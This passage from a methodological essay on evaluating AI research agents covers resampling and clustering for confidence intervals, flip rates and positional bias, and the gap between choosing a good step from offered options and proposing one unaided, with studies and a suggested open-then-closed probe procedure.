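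Resampling is an alternative to the formula. The evaluator draws 19 papers at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs from each, computes the score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores is the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of the same question are not independent. It also cites an estimate that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

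Proposals that appear in several pairs create the same problem. *What Proves You Wrong* has 200 research contexts, each with four proposals that form six pairs, so its 1,200 pairs make 200 clusters. Baig and colleagues' set is harder to divide because a proposal can be paired with several others, which also appear in other pairs. In such a set, an evaluator can resample the proposals and weight each pair by the number of times one of its proposals was drawn multiplied by the number of times the other was drawn.

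Testing a claim about language models in general requires grouping related models. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 models from eight developers and grouped them by developer, because models from one company share training data and methods. With this grouping, the effect of wording exceeded their threshold for practical importance on two of four tasks. It would have exceeded the threshold on all four if they had treated the models as independent.

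### What to report

Four measures give readers most of what they need to judge a score. The results below are for an invented model that answered 80 pairs from 19 papers, five times in each order. A pair counts as flipping if the majority answer differs between the two orders.

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference option in both orders | 60% (48 of 80), margin 15 points | Random guessing would give 25% |
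| Flip rate | 25% (20 of 80) | The remaining 12 pairs went to the distractor in both orders |
| Positional skew | 0.25 | On 15 of the 20 flipping pairs, the model picked the first option both times |
| Disagreement between two answers | 10% within an order, 26% between orders | The excess of 16 points corresponds to a typical shift of 40 points |

The first row should be labeled "accuracy" if the reference option is the one that worked best, and "agreement" if it is only the authors' choice. The evaluator should also report the number of unreadable answers and refusals, and whether the figures are from before or after a correction.

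The report should also name the orders tested. For the models that Ok and colleagues ran in all 24 orders of four options, the average flip rate was 37.7% over the four rotations and 47.2% over all 24. The models and questions were the same, so two published flip rates may differ by that much only because the studies used different numbers of orders.

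## Choosing among offered options versus producing good options

Balanced orders, neutral wording and bias corrections make a probe a better measure of how a model chooses from a list. They don't show whether the model could have written the list. An agent that works alone needs both abilities. Let *c* be the probability that a good next step is among those the agent thinks of, and *s* the probability that it picks a good step when one is there. The chance that it takes a good step without help is then

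unaided success = *c* × *s*.

A forced-choice research probe always lists the reference option, so it sets *c*, the chance that a good option is among those considered, to 1 and measures only *s*, the chance of choosing it. A model with *s* = 0.80 and *c* = 0.35 scores 80% on the probe but takes a good step only 28% of the time when it works alone. Perfect choosing would raise that to 35%, while doubling *c* would raise it to 56%. Another model with *s* = 0.60 and *c* = 0.70 would score only 60% on the probe but take a good step 42% of the time when working alone.

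### What the multiplication assumes

The formula is exact if *s* describes choices from the agent's own lists. Using an *s* measured by a probe risks error, because *s* changes with the alternatives listed beside the good option. For example, if a model prefers the good step to any single alternative by 4 to 1, *s* is 0.80 when only two options are offered. If the agent's own list has four such alternatives and the ratios stay the same, it picks the good step half the time, so *s* drops to 0.50 and unaided success falls from 28% to 17.5%.

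The agent's own alternatives may also be more or less tempting than the evaluator's. They suit the project better than a distractor from another paper, and the agent presumably found them plausible when it wrote them. But a model can sometimes reject its own bad ideas once it sees a better one. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests whether models can write historically plausible answers, reused free answers that had scored less than half marks as distractors beside the correct answer. All the reasoning models could reject their own wrong answers.

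Multiplying the two averages is also correct only if *c* and *s* are uncorrelated across decision points. Suppose half the decisions are familiar to the agent, with *c* = 0.60 and *s* = 0.95, and half are unfamiliar, with *c* = 0.10 and *s* = 0.65. The averages are still 0.35 and 0.80, but unaided success is 32%, because the agent mostly thinks of good steps where it also chooses well. If the two values of *s* were swapped, unaided success would be 24%.

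Finally, *c* depends on how many ideas the agent writes down. If each idea independently has an 8% chance of being good, a list of five contains a good one 34% of the time and a list of twenty 81% of the time, but the longer list is harder to choose from. Many agents announce the next step without writing a list, so an evaluator can measure only the product of *c* and *s*.

*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) makes the same division for mathematics problems in several languages. If all eight of a model's attempts at a problem are wrong, the failure is a generation gap, which voting among those attempts cannot fix. If the right answer is among the eight but a majority vote picks another, the failure is a selection gap. Adding answers in other languages to the vote removed more than half of the average selection gap for both models tested.

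### The same questions with and without options

Four experiments from 2026 compared selecting an answer with producing one. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots questions about one day's news, first with five answer options and then with none. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, tested Hindi, Tamil and Korean kinship terms that English lacks, such as the Hindi word for a father's elder brother. The models had to either pick the term from four options or supply it themselves in a birthday greeting or wedding invitation. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) asked what fills a certain role in one culture's version of a myth and gave the answers for ten cultures as options.

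The fourth experiment is closest to a choice of next step. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used planning problems such as scheduling a meeting or choosing an apartment for a group. The model had to decide whether to act, ask a clarifying question or relax a constraint, and give the specific action, question or changed constraint. It either wrote this response or picked it from four candidates, of which exactly one was fully correct.

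| Questions | Model | Correct when selecting | Correct when producing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Six chatbots together | 86.9% | 70.2% to 71.1% |
| Kinship terms | GPT-OSS-120B | 90.7% | 36.0% |
| Kinship terms | Llama 3.3 70B | 77.9% | 24.2% |
| Myths | Average of open models | 67% | 26% |
| Planning | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 94.6% |
| Planning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 95.6% |
| Planning | Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2% | 87.5% |

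The news result is a range because three models graded the free answers separately. For individual chatbots, the gap ran from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, though Suzgun and colleagues print these gaps with a percent sign. The overall score fell by about 16 to 17 points, or 18% to 19% of the multiple-choice score.

Lucky guesses explain little of that drop. If the chatbots knew some answers and guessed blindly at the rest, a score of 86.9% with five options means they knew 83.6%. Their free answers were still about 13 points worse. The options probably helped in other ways, for example by showing that a figure the chatbot had found was not the one the question asked for. Chandak and colleagues saw this in the models they tested, which first solved a multiple-choice question as if it had no options, then tried again if their answer wasn't on the list.

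The much larger kinship gap is partly due to factors other than knowledge of the terms. When choosing among options, the models did not have to spell the term in its native script, and the distractors were not close alternatives. Llama 3.3 70B wrote no Korean script in any of its 162 Korean messages, so it scored zero on them despite picking every Korean term correctly from the options. Its gap was smaller in Hindi (37 points) and Tamil (21 points). Pardasani and Singh therefore describe the result as a gap between formats and not as proof that the models know the terms.

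The myth experiment gives better evidence that models can hold information they fail to produce. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity identified the right answer 79% of the time, again from ten possibilities. The models came fairly close to that when selecting an answer but were far behind when answering freely. *The Future of Facts* (2026) suggests this is likely because recognizing a fact usually requires choosing among a few tokens, while producing it requires a whole sequence, and each further token is another chance to go wrong.

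Choosing well also doesn't guarantee acting well. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave models a user's stated preference and two situations, only one of which called for following it. One user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee but has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. When choosing from a list, Claude Opus 5 picked the sensible reply, to take the urn coffee. But when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Even when a model had selected correctly in both situations of a pair, its written replies followed the preference in both at least 71.8% of the time. A research agent could similarly pick the cautious experiment in a probe but carry on with its usual approach in a real project.

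### Why production can beat selection

Claude Sonnet 5 did better on the planning problems when it wrote the response itself (87.5%) than when it chose from the evaluator's candidates (83.2%). This could not happen if *s*, its rate of choosing correctly, were the same in both cases, because *c* is at most 1 and so *c* × *s* can't exceed *s*. When it wrote its own response, it must have chosen correctly from whatever it considered at least 87.5% of the time, so the evaluator's list made the choice harder.

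Choosing from a list improved Claude Sonnet 5's results on problems about constraints but worsened them on problems with an unknown preference or an unclear objective. Unnecessary interventions nearly doubled. In those cases, one action was right whatever the missing information turned out to be, and the model only needed to take it. Listing a clarifying question as an option may have made asking seem more reasonable, though Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

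Another possible cause is an initial preference for the wrong option. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model can fail to recover in multiple choice if the correct option starts with a low probability and the reasoning does little to raise it. A model that writes its answer freely has more room to revise it, but can also drift from the question more easily.

The gap between choosing and producing options depends heavily on how the open question specifies the answer. On 2,160 planning problems, Claude Sonnet 5's written responses were fully correct 32.2% of the time under the original instructions and 87.1% under instructions that spelled out the required content. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 50.8% to 94.4%. In the main test, all 720 of its decisions to relax a constraint were right, but none passed the full check because the resulting action was missing from the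 required field. Under the original instructions, both models would have looked far better at selecting options than at producing them.

Asking the models to include evidence for their answers raised GPT-6 Astra's score to 97.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 97.0%, about the same as when they selected from the options offered. An open-ended version of a research probe should therefore specify what a complete answer contains, such as an action, the data it uses and the comparison that follows. Otherwise a low score may only mean that the model left something out.

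### Grading an open answer

Chandak and colleagues recommend grading open answers by answer matching. The tested model is given the question without options and writes an answer. A second model then receives the question, that answer and the reference answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. It doesn't have to solve the question itself.

One comparison of grading methods used Scott's π, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. On difficult mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that matched answers against a reference answer scored 0.97 for agreement with a reliable rule-based grader. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 when it did the same matching, but only 0.72 when it judged answers without the reference. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because models chose correct answers to problems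 that they couldn't solve without the options.

For questions answered in ordinary language, people graded four models' free answers. The best matchers agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Model rankings also changed when free answers replaced multiple choice, although they stayed the same in the news study. So evaluators can't assume that the model that chooses best among offered options also produces the best answers.

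These results hold for questions with one correct answer, and more than half of the original questions failed that requirement or were too vague without their options. A decision point in research usually has several good next steps. Suppose there are ten equally good ones and the record contains only the one the researchers took. An agent that always proposes one of the ten at random matches the record 10% of the time, so answer matching would put its *c* at 0.10 when the true value is 1.

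A longer list of reference answers helps, but nobody can write down every good step in advance. Matching also requires a standard for how close is close enough. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* scores a proposed decision from 0 to 2 on each of three aspects: the part of the project it concerns, the action it takes, and the specific settings. The main score adds only the first two, so a proposal to raise the batch size to 16 counts the same as one to raise it to 32. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had seen only one earlier decision from a project, it averaged 1.26 out of 4, or 1.70 with advice distilled from other projects.

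### How often agents propose good experiments

Kanke avoided a fixed answer key by running the experiments that the agents proposed. Models then judged the 415 proposals and their results, and rated 194 (47%) as sound, valuable and new. The four larger models proposed about three such experiments in every list of five, and the two smaller models proposed about one.

Only 73 of the 194 (18% of all proposals) met a stricter standard, which also required going beyond the original paper in a way that the reviewing models considered non-obvious. If each proposal had independently met the first standard at the average rate, 96% of lists of five would have contained at least one that did. For the stricter standard, the figure would be 62%. The actual figure is probably lower, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote two thirds of the non-obvious experiments that went beyond the paper. So *c* is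 meaningful only once the evaluator has defined what counts as good.

About 66% of the proposals were natural extensions of the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and 5% opened a new direction. Given only the paper, the models had also listed follow-ups they would propose, and 44% of the experiments matched an item on those lists. For one paper, all eight runs of the larger models listed the same check first. Asking more copies of a model for ideas may therefore raise *c* less than the formula for independent ideas predicts.

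Under the first standard, these agents seem limited more by their ability to choose among options (*s*) than by their ability to produce good ones (*c*), since their top-ranked experiments were sound, valuable and new no more often than a random pick from their lists. But models assigned all the labels for these qualities, and two of the three auditors were also among the models tested. Human researchers might have accepted fewer of the proposals.

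*IdeaTaste* compares the ideas that models produce with those that researchers later pursued. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature with a 2025 cutoff, and a judge model compared the proposals with papers published in 2026. The benchmark counts how many of the papers' ideas the proposals match, and uses how often the papers match one another as the human level. The proposals reached 18% of that level on ideas and 26% on cited literature.

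The models were much better at finding the problem than the solution. The table shows the share of 2026 papers on machine-learning systems that had a match for each part of the idea when the models received a topic.

| Compared with the 2026 papers | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
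| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Part of the decline from problem to approach is unavoidable, because approaches are more specific and even the papers seldom share one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell further behind the human level on approaches and plans than on problems. Llama 4 Scout did so here too, but across all areas it stayed at roughly a third of the human level on each part. The team sampled more proposals from two of the models, enlarging the sets by 3.8 to 17 times, but the matching rate leveled off well below the human level.

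An unmatched proposal could still be a good idea that nobody had tried. To check, eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 papers without being told which were which. On a 100-point scale, the proposals averaged 50 for expected success and the papers 71, although they were only four points apart on presentation. Unmatched proposals trailed the papers by 26 points on expected success, and matched ones by 15. This suggests that most unmatched proposals were weaker ideas. However, the reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals were written by AI, which may have affected their ratings.

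Matching is also a poor substitute for judging quality. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any of the other five models but received the lowest ratings, so an evaluator who estimated *c* from matches alone would have ranked it first.

Both studies are relevant to what a forced-choice probe does not test. An option such as "Sort the errors that the detector missed by type" already contains the concrete approach, which was the hardest part for the models in *IdeaTaste* to supply.

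### What better choosing can gain

Foster and colleagues' knockout tournament for a research agent also shows how much an agent can gain from choosing better. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, both wrote the 15 candidate programs at each step and chose among them, so any improvement came from the extra choice, not a stronger model. The agent had 24 hours on one processor for each of 20 tasks, and the team repeated every task ten times. A normalized score of 1 equals the best published result.

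| How the agent chose among its 15 candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reading the plans, code and earlier results | 0.711 |
| By also running short pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By running every candidate and taking the best validation score | 0.748 |
| By running every candidate and taking the best test score | 0.759 |

Pilot experiments captured 70% of the gain available from the best validation score, compared with about 40% for reading alone. The last two rows are upper bounds that no real agent could use, because the time spent running the rejected candidates didn't count toward the 24 hours. The improvements also varied a lot between runs. A guided run beat an unguided one on a randomly chosen task about 59% of the time, and the 95% intervals barely excluded 50%.

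Better choices also saved time. Both guided agents reached the unguided agent's final score after about 15 hours. Longer pilot experiments improved accuracy, but the team limited pilots to five minutes because a pilot's benefit has to justify the time it takes.

The table also shows the limits of selecting from a fixed set of candidates. The difference between random choice and the best validation score is 0.064, and the best published results are another 0.252 away. Always taking the best of these candidates would not have closed most of that distance, though a strategy that sometimes accepted a weaker program to improve it later might have done better. In separate tests on old runs, larger pools contained better top candidates, and the selecting model picked better ones from them.

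Checking a fact is usually easier than recalling it, but an agent can write a plausible machine-learning program much faster than anyone can find out how well it works. The large advantage of selection in the news and kinship tests may therefore shrink or disappear for research choices. No experiment described here has measured selection and free proposal at the same research decision points, so the size of the gap between them in a probe is unknown.

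### How a list changes what people consider

In a 1978 psychology study, *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had six named causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a branch for all other problems. People estimated how many of 1,000 failures belonged to each branch, and assigned 78 to the last one. Another group saw a diagram that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. By the first group's estimates, the last branch should have received 468 now that it also covered those causes, but the second group gave it 140.

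People thus judged the list they saw to be much more complete than it was, and experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. An "other" option in a probe may fail for the same reason, because it indicates that further steps exist but doesn't bring any particular one to mind.

A list can also lead people to choose something they would not have mentioned. Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, asked Americans what was most important for children to learn to prepare for life. When given a list, 61.5% picked "to think for themselves", but only 4.6% gave an answer of that kind without one. Some people may have needed the reminder. Others may have thought it too obvious to mention, or expressed a similar idea in words that the coders categorized differently.

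Similarly, an agent that never proposes checking the test labels may not have thought of it, or may assume that someone has already done it. Asking another copy of the agent "What are you taking for granted about the data?" can help distinguish between these explanations.

### Asking openly before showing the list

Forked copies of an agent let an evaluator compare production and selection at the same decision point. If the agent can't be restored to an earlier state, the evaluator has to ask the open question first, because otherwise the agent will have already seen the options when it answers. Collecting the open answers first is worthwhile even with copies, because those answers may reveal a mistake in the list of options.

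1. Write the evaluator's two options, the open question and the rules for coding a match before collecting any answers.
2. Ask some copies for the single best next step, with no options. Specify the parts of a complete answer.
3. Ask other copies to list five possible steps and then pick one.
4. Show the evaluator's options to a separate group of fresh copies, half in each order.
5. Have two people code whether each open answer matches the reference option, the distractor or neither, without seeing which options the other copies chose.
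6. Take the agent's most common proposal that matches neither option, rewrite it in the same uniform style as the reference option, and show the two side by side to fresh copies in both orders. Don't reveal who wrote which.
7. Ask experts to compare the same two steps under the same conditions, or carry out both if that is affordable.

The coding rules need examples. In the invented project on medical summaries, "Group the detector's mistakes by cause and see which causes the training data lacks" matches the reference option in different words. "Study the failures" is too vague to count, since it names a problem without an approach. "Collect 50 summaries with human errors" proposes the same action on the same part of the project as the distractor, but 50 summaries would support different work from the distractor's 2,000. The coders should treat two steps as different if a difference in settings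 would change what the team does or spends.

Suppose 20 copies each write five steps, and sorting the errors appears on seven of the lists, which gives *c* = 0.35 for that step. The copies pick it from five of those seven lists, so unaided success is 25%. In the closed version, 16 of 20 copies choose sorting, which gives *s* = 0.80 and a predicted unaided success of 28%. The two figures are close, but five out of seven is a very rough estimate of *s* on the agent's own lists, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 92%. The evaluator needs many decision points before concluding that the probe's *s* also applies to those lists.

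If nine of the other lists include checking the test labels, and experts consider that as good as the evaluator's step, then 16 of the 20 lists contain a good step and the agent's *c* is 0.80. The earlier figure of 0.35 measured how often the agent's lists included the evaluator's step.

The combinations of answers have different explanations. The table assumes that the evaluator has repeated each question enough times to find the usual answer.

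| Open answer | Choice from the list | Own proposal against reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | Same step | The agent can both produce the step and choose it |
| Neither | Reference | Reference | The agent recognizes a step that it didn't propose |
| Neither | Reference | Own proposal | The reference only had to beat the distractor |
| Distractor | Reference | Reference | Seeing the reference changed the agent's choice |
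| Reference | Distractor | Same step | The distractor or its wording drew the agent away |
| Distractor | Distractor | Own proposal | The agent has a settled preference for the distractor |

In two rows, the agent's own proposal is the distractor, so the evaluator can take the third column from the closed test.

An agent in the second row may be more useful as a reviewer of other people's ideas than as an independent researcher. This pattern is familiar from other tasks. *The Future of Facts* cites work in which models preferred a stronger model's answers to their own but could not produce answers as good. Giving such an agent more candidates, from people or other models, should help it more than training it to choose.

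The third row needs the expert comparison. If the experts also prefer the agent's proposal, the list was missing a better step, and the probe gave credit for choosing the better of two weak options. If they prefer the reference, the agent overrates its own idea. It may also favor text that resembles its own, even after the rewrite. Kanke found that agents' rankings agreed more with judges from the same provider than with judges from other providers. The evaluator can test for this by replacing the agent's proposal with one of similar quality from another model.

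When an agent proposes the reference but then picks the distractor, the first things to check are the order and wording of the options. If the agent still picks the distractor when these are changed, the distractor may be a good step that the agent hadn't thought of, in which case choosing it would be an improvement. The experts should also compare the reference with the distractor.

Evaluators can also use frequent open answers that match neither option to improve the probe. Schuman and Presser advised survey researchers to ask an open question first and build the list of options from the replies. Evaluators can do the same with a sample of agents and human researchers, then test the new list on models that did not contribute to it.
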